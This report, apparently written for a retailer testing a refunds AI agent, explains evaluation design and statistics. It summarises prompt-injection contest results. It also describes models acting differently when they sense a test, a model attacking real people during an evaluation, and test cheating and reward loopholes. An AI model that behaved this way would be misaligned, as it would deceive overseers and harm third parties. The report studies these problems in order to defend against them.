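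The wording of test requests deserves particular attention. Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five rephrasings of every task and found that some models' success rates depended considerably on the phrasing, even when the meaning was the same. They give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". The retailer could base its simulated customers on past messages, with personal details removed, because a model inventing complaints will probably write more clearly than many real customers.

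The same researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, using interface, login and tool-call errors. They measured robustness as the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate fell from 98% to 93.1% would score 0.95. Most models scored close to 1 and coped better with broken tools than with rephrased requests.

That result is only partly reassuring for a company that moves money. The agent should try again if a payment tool fails before paying, but if the payment goes through and only the confirmation is lost, trying again pays the customer twice. The retailer's testers should therefore inject a lost confirmation as a separate fault and check the total amount paid.

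### Adversarial testing and prompt injection

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the agent fail. Some tests use a fixed list of attacks. Others use an attacker that adapts each attempt based on the result of the last one, which is usually harder to resist.

The largest set of public results comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with other organisations. To succeed, attackers had to hide instructions in material the agent would read, make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

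Anthropic has published results for its own models, broken down by number of attempts. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported the June figures for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Source | Model and task | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Zharmagambetov | 13 models, using tools, writing code or operating a computer | 272,000 across all models | From 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
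| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, writing code in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Digital Applied | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writing code | 200 per scenario | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

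The results for Opus 4.6 show that the type of task can matter more than the choice of model. No attack on it succeeded in one setting, but most attackers succeeded in another. The retailer's refunds agent reads emails from strangers and calls three tools. Neither setting matches that, so the retailer can't use either row as an estimate of its own risk.

They also show why a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would need only about eight attempts, not 200, to reach a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once. Evidently, some targets failed quickly and others resisted many attempts. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one, and should measure it at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

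Newer models have done better on established tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that OpenAI's latest models already scored too close to perfect on the common robustness tests for those tests to be informative, so OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks. Gray Swan has repeated its contest for the same reason, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long business tasks, reports successful attacks even on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and so benefits from finding weaknesses, but a buyer should still not assume that a near-zero attack success rate on an old test will hold against new attacks.

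The retailer's own test might give an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each of 20 targets, such as getting a refund outside the returns window or a second refund on the same order. The 2,000 runs would cost $1,000 plus the specialist's time. The testers would record the share of attempts that succeeded, which the register limits to 1%, and the share of targets the attacker achieved at least once.

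### Correcting an imperfect judge

A model judge is most useful when nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. Suppose the retailer runs a pilot and wants to know how many of 10,000 real cases the agent got wrong. The judge reads every trace alongside the returns policy and flags 454 cases, or 4.54%. That percentage is not the agent's error rate, because the judge makes mistakes too.

Two rates describe those mistakes. **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and **specificity** is the share of correct cases that it passes. The flagged cases are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

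flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the agent's true error rate is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 0.02, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee and colleagues use it to estimate the share of correct answers, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.

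The full counts look like this.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent made an error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Agent was correct | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 454 flags (about 35%) identify real errors. Correct cases outnumber errors by 49 to one, so even the judge's 3% false-alarm rate produces more flags than the real errors do. Over a year of 200,000 cases at $40 per error, the uncorrected flag rate would imply losses of $363,200, compared with $160,000 at the true error rate. Both exceed the $80,000 that the finance director agreed to accept.

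To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, staff label a sample of cases without seeing its verdicts. If the judge flagged 80 of the 100 errors they found, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also flagged 15 of the 500 correct cases, its specificity is 97%. Overall agreement between judge and staff is a poor substitute for these rates. If 2% of cases contain errors, a judge that passed every case would agree with perfect reviewers 98% of the time but find none of the errors.

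The labelled sample has to be large because the correction is very sensitive to specificity. If the true specificity were 96%, the same 454 flags would imply an error rate of 0.7%, within the retailer's tolerance. At 98%, they would imply 3.3%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty from both the test and the labelled sample. With 100 errors and 500 correct cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's error rate is about 0% to 4%, which is too wide to show whether the agent is within the retailer's tolerance.

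Raising the number of correct cases to 5,000 narrows the interval to roughly 1.2% to 2.8%. Labelling all 5,100 cases at $6 each would cost $30,600. But if staff had drawn those cases at random from the pilot, the human labels alone would give an interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. Lee and colleagues also find that a judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone only under some conditions, and a low error rate combined with frequent false alarms makes that less likely.

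The judge is better value for finding errors. Running it would cost $1,000, and staff could then read the 454 flagged cases for $2,724 and find 160 errors. To find as many in a random sample, they would have to read about 8,000 cases, which would cost $48,000.

A company can spread the cost of labelling over many tests if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. The correction allows for errors becoming more or less common, but not for changes in how well the judge recognises them. The retailer should label a new sample when it changes the agent's model, the judge's model or instructions, or the returns policy, because each change can make errors harder or easier for the judge to spot. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add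 up to little more than 1, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

When errors are rare, it is hard to find enough real ones to measure sensitivity. Staff can add known mistakes from the past or plant new ones, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem with an automated monitor that detects when models cheat in tests. It tested the monitor on cheating that staff had found by hand, but still reported its counts as lower bounds because the monitor could have missed other cases.

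### Faulty test cases

A wrong answer key can do more damage than an imperfect judge, because testers tend to trust it. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), cited by Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. If correct work had been marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. An error could also pass an agent that broke the policy.

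Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the 26 sound tasks with their results on the full set. Success rates were considerably higher on the sound tasks for all the models. Measured calibration, or how closely an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, was also better, because the faulty tasks had made agents look overconfident when they were right. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain all the weaknesses researchers have found with τ-bench.

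El Filali and Bedar describe another common fault, in which the instructions leave out a detail that the grader requires, so the agent has to guess. A retailer might make this mistake by asking for "a refund" and marking store credit as wrong, although its policy allows either.

Before testing any agent, two employees can independently work out the correct refund for each case and discuss any disagreement. The testers can then run two simple programs on the whole test set. One follows the correct steps and should pass every case, while the other does nothing and should pass only the cases where no refund is due. After the agents are tested, someone should read every failure and a sample of passes. If several different models all fail the same case, the case itself may well be flawed.

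### Test awareness

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The finding matters to ordinary buyers because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

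A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. In its own behavioural audits, Anthropic tried to measure the effect by examining the models' internal activity. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't measure how much the behaviour changed or whether it got better or worse.

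Earlier experiments suggest that tests make models look better than they are. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Searching traces for remarks about tests will not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research group IAPS, cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

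Testers should not excuse bad behaviour because the agent thought the situation was artificial. In July 2026, during a cyber security evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If an agent pays an excluded refund in a test because it believes the customer is fake, it could wrongly believe the same of a real customer.

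The retailer can check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by running each case in two versions. One version contains obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User" and an order numbered 12345, and the other copies the style of real messages and records. If the agent breaks the policy more often in the realistic version, the retailer should use the failure rate from that version. Matching rates don't rule out a difference, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

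Test awareness probably matters less for honest mistakes, since an agent that misreads a date is likely to do so whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It doesn't affect controls outside the model, such as the order system's block on access to other customers' orders.

### What public benchmarks can tell a buyer

Public benchmarks let a buyer compare models before building anything. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created a widely used coding benchmark. He says a good benchmark consists of work people actually do, and the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on it. If they already score 80%, there is little room to tell later models apart.

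The Remote Labor Index meets both conditions. Mazeika and colleagues built it from real paid freelance projects (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The score is the share of projects on which graders consider an AI agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

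Those figures show that agents have improved quickly at complete pieces of paid work, and that a test of last year's model is a poor guide to this year's. They are also a reason to shortlist Fable 5.2. But they do not imply that the refunds agent would fail 58.7% of the time, because a refund is usually much simpler than a freelance project. They also do not imply that the agent would meet a 99% requirement.

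Like other public benchmarks, the index leaves out the retailer's policy, permissions and customers, and it counts every failure equally, whatever its cost.

The agent tested in a benchmark may also cost more or less to run than the planned system. At high effort, a model typically writes more reasoning before it acts, which adds to the cost. The retailer has budgeted $0.50 per case, which would buy at most 12,500 output tokens from Fable 5.2, before the cost of reading the customer's messages and orders. If the retailer lowers the effort setting or chooses a cheaper model to stay within that budget, it needs to test the agent with that setting or model.

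## Measuring reliability and bounding rare failures

A valid test also needs enough cases to support the decision that depends on it. A few hundred or a few thousand cases can show whether an agent handles nearly all refunds correctly, but it takes hundreds of thousands to show that the agent will disclose customer data no more than once a year.

### Why one run per task misleads

Mehta's experiment showed that a single run can rank models in the wrong order. A single run can also be misleading about individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 benchmark tasks and compared the new scores with the recorded ones. Scores varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. On the repeat runs, scores tended to fall on tasks the agent had passed and rise on tasks it had failed. These changes nearly cancelled out, so they barely affected the average scores.

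If the retailer tests each type of refund once and lets the agent handle the types it passed, some of those passes will have been luck. In the same paper, an agent using a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

### Pass^k

**Pass^k** is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent runs. If the agent completes a task with probability p, its pass^k for that task is p^k. The score for a whole test is the average across its tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where someone can discard the bad attempts, but a retailer can't easily reverse a refund it has already paid.

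Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose both succeed in 98% of runs. The first has a 2% chance of failing on each run, whatever the task, so its pass^8 is 0.98⁸, or 85%. The second always fails 2% of the tasks and never fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 98%. The retailer would probably prefer the second agent, because the retailer could identify the types of case that always fail and send them to staff, while the first agent's failures could occur on any task.

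Testers therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains. Raising the overall 98% to the eighth power would give 85% for both agents.

A task's true success probability is unknown, so testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Ali and colleagues suggest raising the observed success rate to the power k, but this makes agents look too reliable. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, its pass^8 is 43%. Over many tests of ten runs each, the shortcut would give an average of 55%. An unbiased estimate takes every possible set of k runs from the n that testers recorded and counts the share in which all k succeeded. With c successes, that is:

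pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, only 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain no failure, so the estimate is 20%. The estimate for a single task is very rough, but averaging over many tasks makes it useful.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. They ran each task 20 times per model and checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

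| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had succeeded 66.5% of the time on every task, it would have passed almost none of them 20 times in a row. A company could let such an agent handle the tasks it reliably completes, but it should confirm the choice with new runs, because 20 successes don't rule out an occasional failure.

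### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a test result. The simplest formula fails when every run succeeds. It calculates the margin of error from the observed variation, finds none and gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Ali and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for small numbers of runs. For an observed success rate p̂ in n runs, its limits are:

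(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If every run succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Ten successes in ten runs give a lower limit of only 72%, so a supplier could show ten correct refunds in a row from an agent that gets a quarter of refunds wrong.

The finance director requires 99% of refunds to be correct. An agent with no errors would need 381 runs to raise the lower confidence limit on its accuracy to 99%, but a good agent will probably make a few mistakes. With 5 wrong refunds in 1,000 cases, the confidence interval for the error rate is 0.2% to 1.2%, so the true rate could still exceed the 1% allowed. With 10 in 2,000, the interval is 0.3% to 0.9%, and the agent meets the requirement. At $1 per run with a simulated customer, the larger test costs $2,000.

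### The Princeton reliability study

A success rate leaves out much of what a company needs to know about an agent's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also examine how a system fails. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

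The researchers tested agents on GAIA and on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where possible.

They then repeated the tasks with the paraphrases and tool faults described earlier, and with changes to data and tool formats, such as renamed fields or rewritten dates. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, used as a judge, looked for rule violations and rated their severity. The team calculated twelve metrics from these results.

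| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the agent uses the same types of action each time |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and other usage vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail |
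| Robustness | Environment | How much it keeps when formats change |
| Robustness | Prompts | How much it keeps when users rephrase requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result, which reflects both of the above |
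| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The outcome metric for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The first version of the study mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its outcome scores were too low and are unsuitable for comparing agents. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website with the team's results, explains the correction.

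Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules make consistent behaviour easier. If so, an agent with three tools and a written returns policy may be more reliable than one that browses the web.

Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. A retailer shouldn't assume that paying for a larger model will make refund handling more consistent.

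Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and worsened in some recent models. An agent's stated confidence can match its overall success rate of about 80% without showing which cases fall in the other 20%. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted which tasks they would get right no better than chance. This undermines a popular control in which the agent handles the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to staff. The retailer would do better to choose cases for review by amount or type, unless its own tests show that the agent's confidence predicts which cases it gets right.

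### Why safety is not part of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score. They report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint because the worst harms are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

Their safety score has a similar problem, because it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. If an agent disclosed customer data in 1% of cases and every disclosure had the maximum severity, it would still score 0.99. At the retailer's volume, that agent would cause 2,000 disclosures a year. The number of severe violations is more useful here than the score.

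*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same measures but doesn't combine them. It also recommends setting a minimum for each one before the runs begin and reporting how often and how badly the agent failed.

### Limitations of the study

The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of surrounding software, and different software could change the results. The safety results rely on a model judge that makes its own errors. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings companies use. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so its robustness scores don't measure resistance to prompt injection.

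The τ-bench results also come from few tasks. Even an agent that passed all 26 would have a Wilson lower limit of only 87% for its pass rate on similar tasks. Small differences between models on this benchmark are therefore a weak reason to choose one over another.

### Does greater capability make reliability metrics redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept the main objection for perfect agents, which is that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, so a separate consistency score would add nothing.

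Their own data give the objection some support. In the tracker's table, the agents rank in nearly the same order by overall reliability as by accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, where 1 means identical orders. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the metrics to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The most accurate agent also had the most consistent results and token use.

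But accuracy is a poor substitute for the individual metrics. The same five agents succeeded in 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of 32.1%. If they had asked for help whenever they reported low confidence, they would have sent staff a lot of work they could do themselves. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points in a single run and by 30 points over 20 runs. A buyer looking only at average success would badly underestimate the difference.

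The tracker includes no models released after May 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has results for more recent models on easy questions. It also groups related questions into families and measures how often a model answers a whole family correctly in repeated runs.

| Model and effort setting | One run | All four runs of a question | All runs of a question family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
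| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 81.3% | 76.8% | 47.3% |

At its extra high setting, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always repeats its successes on the same question, so the objection is becoming stronger for simple work. The gap is larger across related questions, and larger still at low effort, which a retailer with $0.50 to spend per case might have to use. The questions also don't require the model to change records or deal with customers. Even a 97.8% rate falls far short of the privacy director's limit of one failure in 100,000 cases.

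### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 varied test cases and sees no disclosure. If each run has a probability p of causing one, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

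p ≈ 3/n

By the **rule of three**, 1,000 clean runs put the upper limit on the disclosure rate at 0.3%, or 600 disclosures in a year of 200,000 cases. The agent may be much safer than that, but the test can't show it. Evaluators can also use the rule in reverse to find how many clean runs they need to support a given tolerance.

| Tolerated failures a year | Rate | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1 per run |
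|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3% | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | $600,000 |

The retailer needs 300,000 clean runs to show that the agent meets the privacy director's tolerance of two disclosures a year, and 600,000 for a stricter tolerance of one. An agent with a true rate of one disclosure every four years would still have a 53% chance of failing the stricter test by causing at least one disclosure in 600,000 runs. A single disclosure would raise the upper limit on the estimated rate to about 1.6 a year, and the retailer would have to pay for more runs. It would also have to restart the test whenever it changed the model.

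### Why repeated scenarios count for less

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live work. Writing 100 scenarios and running each one ten times is much easier than writing 1,000, but the repeat runs add less information because an agent that handles a scenario safely once will probably do so again.

The **intraclass correlation**, ρ, measures this similarity. At 0, two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones. At 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result. With m runs per scenario, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is:

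effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 100 scenarios run ten times each with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent runs is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182. The upper limit after a clean test rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%, or 3,300 disclosures a year. More repetition hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of runs of those 100 scenarios would count as only 200 independent runs. A test of 1,000 different scenarios, each run once, costs the same to run as the original and counts as 1,000 independent runs, but the scenarios take longer to write.

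Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error (the typical error in the average) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, about what 47 independent runs would give.

The true correlation may be higher than 0.5. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* measured 0.78 for its Sonnet agent, which would make the retailer's 1,000 runs equivalent to about 125 independent runs. That figure is for benchmark task scores, and the correlation for disclosures could be different. A tester can't estimate the correlation for disclosures from a test that had none, so a cautious tester would count each scenario as a single run. With 100 scenarios, the upper limit on the disclosure rate would be 3%.

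Measuring pass^k still requires running each task more than once. The retailer might therefore run a modest set of common cases repeatedly to check consistency, and run a much larger set of different cases once each to estimate error rates.

### Methods for estimating rare failures

Engineers usually speed up failures by running a product harder or in worse conditions than normal, which is called accelerated testing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list three ways to do this with AI: increasing the rate of use, supplying difficult or faulty inputs, and changing the environment. They also warn that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as the number of tasks or tool calls, as well as a count of failures. To turn the results of an accelerated test into an annual estimate, the retailer has to know how often the difficult conditions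 occur in live work.

**Oversampling risky cases** is the simplest method. Suppose most disclosures happen when two customers have similar names, which is true of 1% of live cases. The retailer runs 3,000 of these cases and 3,000 ordinary ones, and finds six disclosures in the first group and none in the second. The rate in the first group is 0.2%, so the estimate for all cases is 0.2% of 1%, or 0.002%, which is four disclosures a year. Random testing would need 300,000 runs to produce six disclosures at that rate.

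After 3,000 clean runs on ordinary cases, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the disclosure rate, or 198 disclosures a year across the 198,000 such cases. The estimate of four disclosures a year is reasonable only if the retailer has a good explanation of why ordinary cases are safe. If the team has misunderstood what causes disclosures, it will have oversampled the wrong cases.

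**Splitting the failure into stages** means testers don't have to guess which cases are risky. The agent must open the wrong order before it can email the details. In 20,000 runs, the testers might see it open a wrong order 40 times, or 0.2%. They could restore the system to each of those 40 points and continue from there 50 times, for 2,000 continuations in total. If the agent sends the email in 20 of them, or 1%, the combined rate is 0.2% × 1% = 0.002%, which is again four disclosures a year. Because the continuations share only 40 starting points, they provide less evidence than 2,000 independent runs would.

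**Extreme-value methods** extrapolate from the largest results seen so far. Hydrologists use them to estimate floods larger than any on record. The retailer could apply one to the size of overpayments, because the largest in a test may show how quickly bigger ones become less likely. It couldn't apply one directly to disclosures, which either happen or don't. The extrapolation also assumes that larger errors have the same causes as smaller ones. A misplaced decimal point, for example, could produce an overpayment far larger than the method would predict.

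None of these methods gives a dependable rate for deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds a message that works will send it again, so its frequency in a test is a poor predictor of its frequency in live use. Adversarial testing can find such messages but can't show how many remain.

### When technical limits must replace statistical proof

A company can compare the number of failure-free runs needed to show that an agent meets its risk tolerance with the number it can complete each time the agent changes. For wrong refunds, a few thousand runs are enough, so the retailer can rely mainly on testing. For disclosures, it would need at least 300,000, and an attacker could still cause failures more often than the tests predict. In such cases, the company should limit what the agent can do.

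Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more authority than untrusted software would get, with independent checks that the agent cannot waive. The restriction on the order system is such a check, because it rejects every request for an order outside the current customer's account. The retailer then has to prove that ordinary software checks an account number correctly, instead of proving that the model will almost never open the wrong order. Engineers can verify the account check by reading the code and trying each way into the system.

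With that restriction, the agent could disclose data only by opening the right order and sending it to the wrong person, which is possible because its email tool accepts any address. The retailer should therefore make the email system send only to the address on the customer's account, even if the agent supplies another. A disclosure would then require a fault in one of these systems, an outdated address or someone using another customer's account. The retailer can test for system faults, but the other two risks also exist when employees handle refunds.

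Some tasks don't allow such a tight limit. A customer returning a gift may have no account, and the agent might have to search other people's orders to find the purchase. Even if the retailer tested 1,000 gift returns and found no failures, it couldn't show that the agent meets its tolerance. It could have an employee find the order and give the agent only the item and price, or have staff handle gift returns themselves.

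## Building the test environment and keeping evidence

The retailer has to run thousands of tests in which its agent tries to pay refunds and send email. It needs a test environment where these actions can't reach real customers, and records detailed enough that someone can explain each result a year later.

### One test from scenario to result

Suppose a simulated customer wants a refund on $80 headphones bought 41 days ago, outside the 30-day returns window, and insists that an employee promised an exception. The policy allows none. Six parts of the test system handle the case:

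1. **The scenario library** holds the customer's goal, the order data and the correct result, which is no refund.
2. **The simulated business systems** load a fresh copy of that data into an order database, a payment system and a mail server that delivers nothing.
3. **The agent under test** talks to the simulated customer, using the same instructions and tools as in live work.
4. **The graders** compare the payment record with the correct result and search the mail log for other customers' data.
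5. **The trace store** saves every message, tool call and change to the data.
6. **The report** adds the result to the count for the wrong-refund requirement, with a link to the trace.

The harness is the software that runs the agent and passes its tool calls to other systems. El Filali and Bedar treat it as part of what the test measures, because it can change the result. For example, a harness that stops every run after 20 steps would fail an agent that needed 25.

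They also recommend wiping and reloading the data before every run. If the agent pays a refund in one run and the next run uses the same database, the agent may correctly refuse to pay twice, and the grader will count that as an error. Leftover files can also help an agent by showing it an earlier answer.

The retailer can write simple simulations of its business systems or make a separate copy of the real software. Testers can reset a simulated payment system in seconds and make it fail on command. GAIA2, a public benchmark from Meta and Hugging Face, simulates a phone with email, a calendar, contacts and files, and deliberately adds timeouts and other tool errors.

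But a simulation may accept requests that the real system would reject. The retailer's $500 daily limit per card is a setting in the real payment software, so the retailer needs a copy of that software to test whether the limit works. The retailer could use simulations for most runs and the copy to test controls.

### Building the scenario library

The returns policy is the easiest source of scenarios. Each rule should have at least one case that meets it and one that doesn't, such as a return on day 30 and another on day 31. El Filali and Bedar warn that testing only when an agent should act encourages it to act too often, so the library also needs scenarios in which the customer should get nothing.

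Past cases show what customers ask for. A random sample from the last year keeps the mix of easy and difficult cases close to that of live work, and the 99% requirement depends on that mix. Incidents supply rarer cases. If the agent once paid twice because a confirmation went missing, the retailer should keep that scenario in the test set permanently.

A team can start with a small test library because early versions of an agent usually have large faults, and large improvements take fewer runs to detect. With 80 runs of each version, a team would detect a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 80% about four times in five. Detecting a rise from 98% to 99% equally often would take about 2,300 runs of each version.

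Scenarios also need maintenance. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company froze changes to its training environments, which are simulated tasks much like test scenarios, for about a month in April. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and ways to earn a reward without doing the work. Human reviewers had also dismissed some warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so a retailer with a smaller library of scenarios may have fewer faults. Someone still has to be responsible for that library and correct it when the policy changes.

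### Holding scenarios back

Developers who can see every scenario may fix those cases without improving the agent elsewhere. The same happens with public benchmarks. El Filali and Bedar cite GPT-4, which had memorised an identifying code that a benchmark's creators had included to keep the test out of training data.

Suppose the retailer has 4,000 scenarios. It gives its developers a random 2,000, and another team keeps the rest hidden. If the agent gets 99.5% of the visible scenarios right but only 98% of the hidden ones, it fails the finance director's 99% requirement, and the developers have probably tailored it to the scenarios they could see.

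The developers still need to know what went wrong. When the agent fails a hidden scenario, the other team can move that scenario to the visible set and write a replacement. It should also replace some scenarios the agent passes, because repeated testing gradually reveals what the hidden set contains.

### Handling private data

Scenarios based on past cases contain names, addresses and complaints. The retailer should replace the personal details while keeping the facts that affect the refund, such as the price, the purchase date and the order of events. Replacements must be consistent, so that one customer has the same invented name in every record. They should also preserve features of the data that could cause errors. If similar names cause the agent to open the wrong order, giving every customer a distinctive name would hide the problem.

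Programs can replace entries in a name or address field, but customers also put personal details in the text of their messages. Someone should therefore read a sample of the converted messages. The invented email addresses can use a domain that the retailer owns, so any email accidentally sent outside the test reaches the retailer instead of a stranger.

Traces from a pilot with real customers need stricter treatment than those from simulated runs. The privacy director should decide who can read the pilot traces and when staff must delete them.

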